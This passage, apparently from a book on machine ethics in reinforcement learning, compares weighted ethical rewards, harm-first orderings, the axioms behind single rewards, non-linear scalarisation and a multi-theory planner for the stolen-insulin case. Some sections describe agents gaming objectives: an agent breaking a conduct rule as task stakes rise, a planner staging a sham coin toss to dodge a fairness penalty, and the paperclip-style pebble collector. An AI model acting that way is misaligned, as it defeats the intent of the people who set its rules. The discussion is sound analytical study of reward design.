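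To calculate the hull, the designer has to know the transition probabilities, including how the neighbour moves. The calculation also finds the ethical-optimal policy, so a designer who can do it could give that policy to the agent directly. The guarantee is most useful if the designer wants to train a learning agent anyway, perhaps because it will later have to adapt. Even with the guarantee, the agent will still hit its neighbour while it learns.

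The agent also has to learn well enough to find the best policy. With a weight of 0.71, the ethical policy totals 2.29 and the regimented one 2.28. An agent using Q-learning can learn this difference on a small grid, but one using a neural network that estimates returns with an error of 1% might not. A larger weight would leave more room for error, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest one to interfere as little as possible with how the agent learns.

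### Raising the prize

The required weight depends on the size of the task reward. Suppose reaching the destination earns 40 instead of 20, and the designer keeps the weight at 0.71. The following totals are calculated from the published returns and don't appear in either paper.

| Policy | Total with a prize of 20 | Total with a prize of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncivil | 1.12 | 7.98 |
| Regimented | 2.28 | 6.36 |
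| Ethical | 2.29 | 5.65 |

With the larger prize, the agent does best by pushing the litter out of its way at once, even though this hits the neighbour half the time. For the ethical policy to beat the other two again, the weight would have to exceed 1.3. In general, for a prize P of 20 or more, it has to exceed

(1 + 0.3P) / 10

The 0.3 comes from the discount factor. By arriving one step later, the agent loses 1 for the extra step and 30% of the prize. The larger the prize, the more the agent loses by walking to the basket first. Without discounting, all three policies would earn the full prize, and a weight of about 0.13 would be enough for a prize of any size. Even without discounting, the required weight would depend on the prize if a civil agent sometimes failed to arrive.

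The designer can recalculate the weight whenever the rewards change. If the prize varies from trip to trip, the designer can base the weight on the largest prize, since any weight above the minimum also works. With prizes of up to 100, a weight above 3.1 would make the ethical policy better than the other two. This method requires a known upper limit, because no fixed weight can ensure that the ethical policy stays best if the task reward can grow without bound.

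The required weight also depends on the scale of the rewards. In the 2022 version, the penalty for hitting the neighbour is 1 instead of 10 and the reward for using the basket is 1, so the required weight rises from 0.7 to 7. One passage of that paper still gives the weight as 0.71. With the new rewards, that weight would make the uncivil policy best, with a total of about 4.3 compared with less than 2 for the others. The slip is harmless in a published example, but an engineer who copied the number could train an agent to follow the uncivil policy.

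Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, prove a related result about an agent that has to choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. Unlike the agent in the litter game, it chooses partly at random. The probability that it completes the task is

σ(θ_T · u_T − θ_C · u_C)

Here u_T measures how much is at stake in the task, and u_C measures how much is at stake in the rule. The weights θ_T and θ_C are fixed. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two sides balance. If θ_T is above zero, the probability approaches 1 as the task becomes more valuable, even where people never approve of breaking the rule. An assistant that should never share a certain document will therefore almost certainly share it if the request is urgent enough.

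In one of their examples, the weights that fit best are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule. If people never approve of the violation in a given situation and u_C is 2.5, then by the formula the agent breaks the rule about 0.5% of the time when u_T is 1, 29% when it is 3, and 97% when it is 5. Setting the task weight θ_T to zero prevents this increase, but then the agent completes the task at most half the time, even in situations where people usually want it done.

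Brennan and colleagues' result is compatible with the guarantee for the litter game. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose the weight after examining every reward in a finite problem, whereas Brennan and colleagues consider stakes that keep rising after the weights have been fixed. An agent that leaves the environment it was designed for could easily face such stakes.

Brennan and colleagues suggest letting the agent learn how often people reward each choice in each situation, without considering how much the task is worth. In their simulation, this agent broke the rule about 0.7% of the time at u_C = 2.5, at every level of task stakes it had experienced. They acknowledge that the agent will learn whatever its environment rewards, good or bad. If it later trains where only completed tasks earn rewards, it gradually unlearns the rule.

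### Counting harm before good

A designer can avoid the problem of outbidding by giving harm priority instead of a weight. Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, do this in a model where each step can promote or demote several values. The designer first labels each value as positive, negative or neutral. Honesty would usually be positive and greed negative, while obedience might be either. The program then keeps four separate counts:

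- good caused, when a step promotes a positive value;
- harm caused, when a step promotes a negative value;
- good undone, when a step demotes a positive value;
- harm repaired, when a step demotes a negative value.

The agent first looks for the policies that do the least harm, and then for those among them that do the most good. Repairing harm makes up for most of the harm done, but not all of it, because otherwise the agent could cause harm and repair it as if nothing had happened. The harm score is

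harm caused − harm repaired + ε × harm repaired

where ε is between 0 and 1. Stojanovski and colleagues give an example with three policies. The last column here uses ε = 0.1 for illustration.

| Policy | Good caused | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Green | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The blue policy ranks first, although the red one does more good. If ε were zero, the green and blue policies would tie. With this ordering, no amount of good can make up for even slightly more harm.

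This method would solve the litter game without a weight. If hitting the neighbour counts as a harm and using the basket as a good, the uncivil policy ranks last because it does harm, and the ethical policy then ranks above the regimented one because it does more good. Raising the reward for arriving would not change this ranking. But the model has no reward for the task, so the designer would have to add one to give the agent a reason to go to work after using the basket.

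If standing still does no harm, giving priority to avoiding harm can make the hospital robot stop at the side passage, just as forbidding any chance of a collision would. The designer could count a late delivery as a harm, but then one late delivery would count as much as one collision. This is because Stojanovski and colleagues record only whether a step promotes or demotes a value, not by how much, and treat all values as equally important. They leave ranking values to future work.

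### Can the order of values be fixed?

Rodriguez-Soto's group later extended their approach to several values. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, the agent in this 2026 version maximises the reward for each value in turn, in a fixed order of importance. They object that the importance of a moral consideration depends on the circumstances. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner should break the promise to save a drowning child. But the child's welfare need not come first if the child has only lost a ball.

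Defenders could reply that the designer can rank narrower values. Protecting a child's life might come above keeping promises, and cheering a child up might come below it. The designer can also include the circumstances in the state and vary the reward accordingly. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues already say that the moral worth of an action depends on its context. These replies work for cases the designer has thought of, but as the cases multiply, the rewards depend less on the ranking and more on the designer's separate judgements.

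Knoks and Slavkovik also object that the ranking includes "achievement", the agent's success at its own task, among the moral values. Achievement can't rank first, but it can rank above some of the other values, and the agent may then sacrifice something moral for its own success. This objection doesn't apply to the litter game, where the agent pursues its own goal only by choosing among ethical policies. They say that putting achievement last would have the same effect and be a natural way to understand such an agent.

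### Can a number be a reason?

Knoks and Slavkovik's deeper worry is that a single reward reduces different moral reasons to one number. In ordinary moral thinking, several reasons can count for or against the same action, and some, such as a promise and an injury, seem to differ in kind and not just in amount. Knoks and Slavkovik credit Rodriguez-Soto's group for using several reward functions, since each can stand for a different respect in which an action is good or bad.

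*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis, illustrates the problem using a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. Someone is drowning in the river, and someone else is standing on the bridge, blocking the robot's way to the rescue. Pushing past might knock that person into the water. If the robot maximises a reward, its decision depends on whether the expected reward for the rescue outweighs the expected penalty for the push.

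The thesis proposes a robot that derives its obligations from facts. A person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason not to push past. If the robot can't meet both obligations, it follows the one with higher priority. A person who acts as its moral judge can correct it by pointing out a reason it missed or a priority it got wrong. The robot then applies the correction wherever the same facts arise, and anyone can inspect the reasons for its actions.

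The litter agent can offer some of this. In the 2022 version, each penalty belongs to a named norm, so a programmer can look up which norm the agent would have broken by pushing the litter in a certain direction. The designer can also add a missing norm and recalculate the weight. But when two norms conflict, the only explanation available is that one total was higher than the other. For litter, it seems reasonable to have the reward produce the right action and let people supply the justification. This is less convincing on the bridge, where people may disagree about the right action and want to know what the robot took into account.

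The reason-based robot has a similar difficulty with priorities. The thesis suggests that it may rank reasons the same way in every context, so that morally irrelevant changes won't alter its behaviour. This ranking is close to the fixed order that Knoks and Slavkovik criticise. If rescue always comes first, the robot will push past the person on the bridge whether the chance of knocking them into the river is 1% or 90%. An agent that compares expected rewards would at least respond to the difference.

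## One treatment, two patients: what a sum of rewards cannot say

A hospital has one course of a drug and two patients, Ana and Ben, who need it equally. Half a course would help nobody. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin instead of simply picking one of them, because a toss gives both a chance.

Suppose a planner makes the decision and earns a reward of 1 for treating either patient. Treating Ana is worth 1, treating Ben is worth 1, and tossing a coin is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The planner has no reason to toss, and if the toss takes a minute and minutes carry a penalty, it has a reason not to. Different rewards would not help. If treating Ana earns a and treating Ben earns b, a toss that picks Ana with probability p is worth

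pa + (1 − p)b

This is an average of a and b, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. A planner that scores only who gets the drug therefore never strictly prefers a coin toss. When a and b are equal, it will break the tie arbitrarily, perhaps by taking the first name on the list, in which case Ana gets the drug every time.

The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967, in a comment on John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Harsanyi had shown that if a society and its members all follow the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and the society is indifferent whenever every member is, it must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Diamond was willing to accept the axioms for one person's choices, but not for choices about who gets what.

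### What a single number assumes

The axioms come from the game theorists John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use them to examine a claim by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number. The axioms concern preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each:

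- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of the same third lottery, C, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

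Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if we can give each outcome a number so that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected number. Transitivity is the least controversial, though some philosophers reject it. The other three each conflict with a moral judgement that many people make.

### Completeness: two years of life or a man's sight

Suppose the drug would give Ana two more years of life or restore Ben's sight. Someone might conclude, after long thought, that neither use is better. If that meant the two were equally good, an extra week of life for Ana would make treating her the better choice. But the choice seems just as hard with the extra week.

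Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz treated it as the mark of incommensurability that neither of two options is better than the other, yet a third option can be better than only one of them. No reward function can reproduce this pattern. If two years and restored sight both earn 1, then two years and a week earns slightly more than 1, so the planner treats Ana.

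Raz concluded that the options cannot be ranked, and that reason leaves people free to choose either. Ruth Chang used the same argument to conclude that such options can be compared, but are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Sceptics reply that one option may be better without our knowing which, since an extra week would also fail to settle the choice for someone who was just unsure.

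The disagreement matters to a designer. If one use is better but we don't know which, the planner can treat the answer as a hidden fact and look for evidence, as the robot at the burning room did. If neither is better, there is no evidence to find, and the planner will choose between Ana and Ben based on whichever numbers the designer writes down.

A designer can drop completeness by accepting a range of exchange rates instead of one. Suppose restoring sight scores 1 and a year of life scores anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Two years then score between 0.8 and 1.2, and two years and a week between about 0.81 and 1.21. If the planner ranks one option above another only when the first scores higher at every rate in the range, it ranks two years and a week above two years for Ana, but ranks neither above or below restoring Ben's sight. It can then hand the choice to a person.

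Such a planner also needs a memory. Without one, it might begin with a plan that gives Ana two years and a week, switch to restoring Ben's sight because that is no worse, and then switch to giving Ana only two years because that is no worse than restoring Ben's sight. Each switch is permissible, but Ana has lost a week and nobody has gained anything.

### Continuity: treating someone who has refused

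Many people think a hospital must never treat a patient against her will, whatever good it would do. Suppose Ana's file records that she agreed to the drug, but there is a small chance, q, that the file is wrong. The planner can treat her today or wait until tomorrow, when a nurse will have checked with her.

Let treatment today with her consent earn 10, treatment tomorrow with her consent 9, and treatment against her will −1,000. Treating her today is better whenever

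10(1 − q) − 1,000q > 9

which means any q below one in 1,010. A larger penalty would lower the limit, but continuity guarantees that there is always a break-even point. If the duty is absolute, there isn't one, because any chance of violating it makes today's treatment worse than tomorrow's.

The planner could instead keep two numbers and compare the second only if the first is tied, as Stojanovski and colleagues' planner does when it ranks harm before good. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then the next. Bowling and colleagues note that Melvin Hausner generalised the theory to allow such orders in 1953 by dropping the continuity axiom.

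A single number cannot rank policies this way if the risk can take any value between 0 and 1. At each level of risk, a policy with a large benefit must score higher than one with a small benefit, so each level needs its own stretch of the number line, separate from the others. Each stretch contains at least one fraction. But fractions can be put in a numbered list and the levels of risk cannot, so there are too few fractions for every level to have its own.

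This doesn't contradict the guarantee for the litter game, where the weight only had to be large enough to rule out a finite number of policies. When policies can use any probability, they again form a continuum.

An absolute order can also keep the planner from acting, as it could stop the hospital robot at the side passage. A nurse can make mistakes too, so the planner would keep postponing the treatment for one more check. Most people who call the duty absolute would presumably treat Ana at some point. For them, a very large finite penalty may be close enough, if someone has worked out which risks it allows.

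### Independence: the coin

In the original case, Ana and Ben need the drug equally, and treating either is equally good. By independence, replacing "treat Ana" with "treat Ben" in a lottery does not change how good the lottery is. If we make this replacement in the coin toss, Ben gets the drug whether the coin lands heads or tails. The original toss is therefore exactly as good as treating Ben. Anyone who thinks the toss is better has to reject independence or find a mistake in how we described the outcomes.

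The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), took the second course. If the hospital simply picks Ana, it treats Ben unfairly, which it wouldn't have done if he had lost a fair toss. "Ana is treated after a fair toss" and "Ana is treated because the hospital picked her" are therefore different outcomes, and a planner can give them different numbers without violating any axiom.

For a designer, this means recording in the state whether there was a toss and who won it, and setting a penalty for unfairness. Suppose the planner loses 0.1 for giving the drug to anyone who has not won a toss, and loses 0.01 for tossing. When the patients' needs are equal, tossing and obeying the result is worth 0.99 and picking someone without a toss is worth 0.9, so the planner now tosses.

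Suppose next that Ana would benefit half as much again as Ben, so that treating her earns 1.5, and that the designer thinks she should simply get the drug. The planner has three options:

- Give the drug to Ana without a toss: 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4.
- Toss and obey the result: 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.01 = 1.24.
- Toss, and treat Ana whoever wins: 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.4 − 0.01 = 1.44.

The planner's best option is a sham lottery. It tosses a coin, avoids the penalty if Ana wins, and overrules the coin and treats her anyway if she loses. To prevent this, the designer needs a separate, larger penalty for overruling a toss, which must exceed 0.18 with these numbers. The penalties also set a trade-off between fairness and health, because they determine how much more Ana must benefit before the planner stops tossing.

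If we may redescribe outcomes whenever a preference breaks an axiom, the axioms no longer rule out any preference. Broome proposed that we distinguish two outcomes only if the difference between them could justify preferring one to the other. By this test, we can count unfairness to Ben as a difference but not the colour of the coin. The designer therefore has to make a moral judgement about which differences count before the axioms can be of any use.

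A designer who doesn't want to assign fairness a numerical value can instead set a limit that requires Ana and Ben to have equal chances of getting the treatment. Always choosing Ana or always choosing Ben breaks this limit, but picking one of them at random with equal odds respects it. Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that goals with limits on expected totals can violate both independence and continuity. The limit therefore expresses Diamond's judgement directly, but the theory that justifies using a single number no longer applies.

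### Ten hours, no hours, or four each

A weighted sum can also fail when the good can be divided. A care robot has ten hours to help two residents, Clara and Dan, who live at opposite ends of a building. It can spend all ten hours with Clara, all ten with Dan, or four with each, because splitting the time uses two hours for travel and recharging.

A weighted sum gives Clara's hours a weight w between 0 and 1 and Dan's hours a weight of 1 − w. Giving the treatment to Clara scores 10w, giving it to Dan scores 10(1 − w), and sharing it scores 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no weight makes the robot share. Sharing is a compromise that lies inside the convex hull, though no other option gives both residents at least 4 hours.

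Other rules do select four hours each. Scoring each option by the hours the worse-off resident gets gives 0, 0 and 4. Adding the square roots of the two residents' hours gives 3.2, 3.2 and 4. Both rules are non-linear scalarisations, meaning that they combine the two totals into one number by something other than a weighted sum. They can disagree with each other. If the alternative to four hours each is 100 hours for Clara and 3.9 for Dan, the worse-off rule still selects four each, but the square-root rule selects the unequal plan by about 12 to 4. The designer has to decide how large a loss to Clara is justified by six more minutes for Dan.

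### Averaging first or scoring first

The robot could also toss a coin each morning and spend the whole day with the winner. Each resident would then get five hours a day on average, which is more than four, but on any given day one of them would get nothing.

The coin beats sharing only if we average before applying the worse-off rule. Averaging first gives the coin a score of min(5, 5) = 5 and sharing a score of 4. If we apply the rule to each day and then average, the coin scores 0 and sharing still scores 4. Researchers call averaging first "scalarised expected returns" and applying the rule first "expected scalarised returns". With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference.

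Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon give a commercial version of the problem in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*. A delivery company has two large clients and wants to keep both. Sending a truck to one client at random on each run treats them equally on average, but in any run the other client receives nothing and might end its contract. A better policy tracks the deliveries so far and serves whichever client has received fewer.

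The same two calculations give different results for the coin toss over the drug. Each patient gets a 1 if treated and a 0 otherwise. If the planner averages each patient's value over the toss and then applies the worse-off rule, the toss scores 0.5 and picking Ana scores 0, so the planner strictly prefers the toss, as Diamond wanted. If it applies the rule to each outcome and then averages, both options score 0, because one patient always goes untreated.

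Many people would say that the hospital should toss a coin and the robot should share, but neither order recommends both. Averaging first recommends a coin in both cases. Scoring first recommends sharing for the robot but rates the hospital's toss the same as picking Ana. A designer could get both recommendations by adding the two scores with equal weight. The toss then beats picking Ana by 0.25 to 0, and sharing beats the robot's coin by 4 to 2.5. This works because equal chances and equal results are separate aims, and a coin provides only equal chances.

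The period over which the robot adds up the hours also matters. The table shows the worse-off rule applied to three policies over two days.

| Policy | Score each day, then add | Score each two-day total, then average | Average the two-day totals, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share every day | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Clara one day, Dan the next | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin every day | 0 | 5 | 10 |

If help can wait a day, taking turns is better than sharing because it saves travelling time. But if Clara needs help to eat, only the first column makes sense.

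*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) argues that some decisions call for several of these columns at once. Its example is a workplace with three employees and three jobs that expose people to a toxic substance. A large dose in one day, a moderate dose over a month and a small dose over years can each do harm, and the harm does not rise in proportion to the dose. In the simulation, a planner assigns the jobs each day for 30 days. An employee's dose depends on the job's toxicity, the employee's skill and some random variation.

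The team trained four agents: one on a daily score, one on a monthly score, one on a score for the long-run average, and one on the product of all three. The daily agent mostly left people in the jobs that matched their skills. By the published figures, this gives the most skilled employee about 17.5 units a day, below the daily threshold of 25, but 525 over the month, above the monthly threshold of 400. The monthly agent rotated the jobs and kept everyone near 400. The long-run agent protected the two more experienced employees and often gave the least experienced one the most toxic job. The combined agent did this even more.

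Mertens and colleagues take the differences as evidence that the choice of timescale matters. Checking their monthly formula, which the paper does not do, suggests another explanation for some of them. Each employee's score falls from 1 towards 0 along an S-shaped curve as the dose rises, and is 0.5 at the threshold. If all three employees are at the threshold, the total is 1.5. If the least experienced one does the most toxic job all month, that employee scores about 0 and the other two about 1 each, for a total of nearly 2. Monthly doses vary too little for this comparison to depend on whether averaging comes before or after scoring. Giving one employee the most toxic job all month therefore scores higher under both objectives, and the agent with monthly scores had apparently not found the best policy for its objective. The agents used different learning algorithms, with three training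 runs each, which may explain the contrast.

The example also shows that a non-linear score can fail to protect the worst-off. An S-shaped curve is nearly flat at high doses, so once an employee is far over the threshold, further exposure barely lowers the total. The worse-off rule has no such flat stretch, and its score depends entirely on whoever is worst off.

### Tasks that no reward expresses

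A designer may not be able to avoid weighted sums by writing a cleverer reward for each step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied Markov rewards, the kind used in the earlier cases, which depend only on the current step. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible runs, and for each definition they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

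One of their examples is an agent on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always moves the same way. Another has two states and two actions, and the agent has to choose a different action in each state. The care robot would face this problem if it had a morning shift and an afternoon shift and had to help Clara in one and Dan in the other, in either order. Let the morning rewards be m(C) and m(D) and the afternoon rewards n(C) and n(D). The acceptable plans earn

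m(C) + n(D) and m(D) + n(C)

and the unacceptable plans, which leave someone out, earn

m(C) + n(C) and m(D) + n(D)

The two acceptable plans together earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones. If the acceptable plans each earn 10, the unacceptable ones earn 20 between them, so at least one earns 10 or more. No choice of four numbers makes both acceptable plans better than both unacceptable ones.

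The robot can solve the problem if its state records whether it helped Clara or Dan in the morning. The designer can then reward it for helping the other patient in the afternoon.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient way to test whether a suitable reward exists for a set of acceptable policies. The test calculates how often each acceptable policy, and each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action, visits each state. It then looks for a reward under which all the acceptable policies tie and all the others earn less. This search is a linear program, so it either finds such a reward or establishes that none exists. The team ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The more the acceptable policies differed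 from each other, the fewer sets had one.

The test requires a complete model of the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that even when some reward can express a task in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. A reward that makes a care robot fair in one building might therefore fail in another, even if each building has a suitable reward of its own.

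*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) extends this work to agents with several rewards. It proves that for every set of policies that don't involve chance, there is a set of rewards that characterises it. In the two-shift problem, for example, the designer could count Clara's shifts and Dan's shifts separately and require at least one for each.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a rule for combining several rewards can be replaced by a single reward that ranks all policies in the same order. They prove that this is possible only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum, and compare this result to Harsanyi's theorem. No single reward can replace the worse-off rule, a lexicographic order, or the rule "maximise one reward once another has reached a threshold", except in special cases where one of the rewards makes no difference.

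This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the proof concerns the order of all policies, not which policy comes first. Skalse and Abate note that a Markov reward can make any single policy best if that policy always takes the same action in a given state. The care robot will share if the designer gives it 1 for sharing and 0 for anything else, but then it is only carrying out the designer's decision. If a broken lift left only one hour for each resident, the robot would still share, although a designer who accepts some inequality might want it to stop.

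They argue that the whole order matters in practice because a learning program seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies it might find. For example, a care robot that never quite learns to share should at least learn something close to sharing.

Skalse and Abate prove similar limits for two other kinds of goal. The first is caution about risk, such as preferring a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and every sequence of steps is possible, no Markov reward can add this caution to the original returns, because a new reward that keeps the returns in the same order can only multiply them all by a positive number and add a constant. The second concerns what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". A hospital might similarly want a planner to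 keep open the possibility of stopping a treatment. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which this is possible and penalise the rest, but must redo the list for every new environment.

### When one number is enough

Bowling and colleagues ask which preferences a Markov reward can express. The four axioms provide a number, u, for each complete history of what has happened. A designer could use the change in u after every step as the reward, but its size might then depend on everything that has happened since the start.

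To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step, t, in front of both. The axiom requires the difference in value between them to be γ(t) times what it was before, where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r and a discount γ such that

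u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every step t and every history h. The discount may differ from step to step, unlike the constant discount in the earlier cases.

The two-shift problem violates the fifth axiom. After a morning with Clara, an afternoon with Dan is better, and after a morning with Dan, an afternoon with Clara is better. Multiplying a difference by a number from 0 to 1 can shrink or remove it, but cannot reverse it. Adding the morning's work to the state fixes this. Bowling and colleagues say the same remedy works for an example in which an agent has to reduce the variation in its total reward.

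Memory therefore fixes only violations of the fifth axiom. To restore independence in the drug case, the designer has to count unfairness as part of the outcome. No addition to the state can create a break-even point for someone who accepts no risk of violating a duty, or rank options that have no ranking.

Bowling and colleagues say their result states what the reward hypothesis requires, without confirming or refuting it. They respond to evidence that people violate the axioms by arguing that people may pursue their goals irrationally even when the goals themselves, expressed rationally, fit the axioms. This is a good reply when the violations are slips of reasoning, but a weaker one to Diamond, who thought that preferring the toss was reasonable and that the axiom was wrong.

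### Is reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) went further than Sutton in *Reward is enough*, proposing that intelligence and all its associated abilities could arise from an agent maximising reward in a rich enough environment. In one of their examples, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually build a company.

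They regard reward as a single number and write that it "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" as well as attitudes to risk. They also see methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases, and think these methods would not usually generalise.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, answer that the single number is the special case, because an agent built for any number of rewards can also work with one, but not the other way round. Weighted combinations miss some compromises, such as four hours each, and cannot represent a lexicographic order. An agent that learns about each objective separately can also adapt quickly if people change their priorities, while one that has only received the total may have to start learning again.

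The two papers disagree less about the mathematics than their titles suggest. Skalse and Abate's proof rules out rewards that depend only on the current state and action, whereas Silver and colleagues describe reward more loosely, as a number the agent observes. If the care robot receives no reward until the evening, and then one equal to the number of hours the worse-off resident received, it will share the hours between the residents. A single number can represent any non-linear score of a complete day, as long as something records the day's totals. A score of the average over many days is harder to express this way, because no single day determines it.

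Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and the relative importance of each changes with the situation. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a single reward can also depend on the situation and make food worth more to a hungry animal. They also accept that evolution optimises only for reproduction, and that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal ones, but they argue that building in several objectives from the start is more practical than waiting for an agent to develop them.

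Vamplew and colleagues' case is strongest on safety and accountability. The pebble collector resembles the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Silver and colleagues present the pebble example as a route to intelligence and do not say which reward would produce an agent that respects people. Vamplew and colleagues want designers to keep a separate record for each objective, so that people can see which trade-off led to a bad decision and change it. If an agent meets a trade-off it was not prepared for, such as one caused by a parrot loose in an automated factory, it can ask a person or shut down safely if there is time.

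Keeping the objectives separate postpones the choice between them but does not remove it. The care robot still has to act this morning, so someone has to give it a rule for whether to help Clara, Dan or both. Vamplew and colleagues accept this and assign the choice to a utility function that people can review. Unlike with a single reward, the reviewers can still see how many hours each resident received.

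Later work has focused on making such rules practical. Skalse and Abate suggest that if a non-linear score changes smoothly with the totals, an agent can improve its policy through small changes that raise the score. According to Mertens and colleagues, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) study how to optimise general non-linear functions of how often an agent visits each state. When Singh and colleagues (2026) trained the survival-game agents with a budget of killings, they scored each episode and then averaged the scores.

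Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, share the concern that a single reward hides moral trade-offs, and recommend giving each virtue its own reward. They also ask whether any learning agent can avoid turning all its ethical guidance back into one number. If it can't, they write, the fault may lie in the structure of reinforcement learning and not in any particular algorithm. The care robot example suggests that reducing everything to one number does less damage if it happens late. A score calculated from each resident's hours can favour the worse-off resident, but once the robot has added the hours together, it can't distinguish ten for Clara and none for Dan from five for each.

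## Stealing insulin: planning when moral theories disagree

Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman discussed this case in 1992, and Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) use it in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* to test a planner that applies several moral theories at once. The care robot in the last case had to combine two people's hours, but this planner has to combine a theory based on the number of deaths with a rule against theft, and these have no common unit.

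### Waiting or stealing

In the simplest version, Hal's next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying each hour. If he steals Carla's insulin, it may not be enough for him, and Carla may need it.

| Plan | Outcome | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal survives both hours | 0.16 | 0 |
| Wait | Hal dies | 0.84 | −10 |
| Steal | Both live | 0.60 | 0 |
| Steal | Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 |
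| Steal | Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Steal | Both die | 0.10 | −20 |

The utilities come from act-utilitarianism, in which the value of an act is its total effect on everyone's wellbeing. Waiting has an expected utility of −8.4 and stealing −5, so under this theory the planner should steal. The other theory is an absolute rule against stealing and doesn't use numbers. A plan breaks the rule if it has any chance of leading to a theft, so under this theory the planner should wait.

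The people responsible for the planner may rank the theories, in which case the planner follows the higher-ranked one. If they give two theories the same rank, because they have no preference or don't know which is right, the planner needs another way to choose.

### Could Hal defend his choice afterwards?

Kolker and colleagues use hypothetical retrospection, a procedure that the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson proposed for decisions with uncertain outcomes. The decision-maker imagines each possible outcome and asks whether the choice would still seem right, given what was known at the time. For example, a company might choose between making a beauty product and researching a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will regret missing the chance to save lives. It would have nothing to regret about researching the drug, even if the research failed, because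 the risk was worth taking.

An earlier paper, *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), applied the procedure to single actions. The 2025 planner applies it to whole plans, in five steps:

1. It evaluates plans separately under each theory, in that theory's own terms. Utilitarianism gives an expected utility, and the rule gives a yes or a no.
2. It searches for plans worth considering. Rough estimates of what each theory could hope for from a given situation tell it where to look, so it can skip situations that no promising plan would reach. It drops any plan that another plan beats under one theory and at least matches under the rest. For example, waiting an hour and then stealing breaks the rule and has an expected utility of −8, so the planner drops it in favour of stealing at once.
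3. It lists every way that each remaining plan could turn out, with its probability.
4. For each of these outcomes, it asks two questions on behalf of each theory. Could another plan have led to something better? And was that other plan already the better choice in expectation? If both answers are yes, the theory has an objection to the plan in that outcome. A higher-ranked theory that prefers the plan can block the objection.
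5. It multiplies the number of objections in each outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. Kolker and colleagues call the total the plan's "non-acceptability", and the planner chooses the plan with the lowest.

The second question in step 4 distinguishes a bad decision from bad luck. If Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, his decision is still acceptable under utilitarianism, because stealing gave the best odds.

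When the two theories have equal rank, utilitarianism objects to waiting whenever Hal dies, so waiting scores 0.84. The rule objects to stealing in every outcome, so stealing scores 1.0. The planner therefore tells Hal to wait, although he will probably die. (The paper's formula, read literally, counts a separate objection for each outcome of the rival plan, and would give stealing 3.0. The published scores count each theory once.)

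The scores don't depend on how bad a death is. If each death had a utility of −1,000 instead of −10, waiting would still score 0.84 and stealing 1.0, because the answers to both questions depend only on which of two things is better, not by how much. This keeps a theory from gaining influence by using large numbers, but it also means that a rule against theft counts the same whether Hal's plan could save one life or a thousand.

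Hansson's own procedure also considers how the choice would look at points along the way, whereas the planner considers only final outcomes. Kolker and colleagues leave out plans that choose actions at random, partly because they think randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions, so their planner could not toss a coin to choose between Ana and Ben.

### Why a longer wait changes the answer

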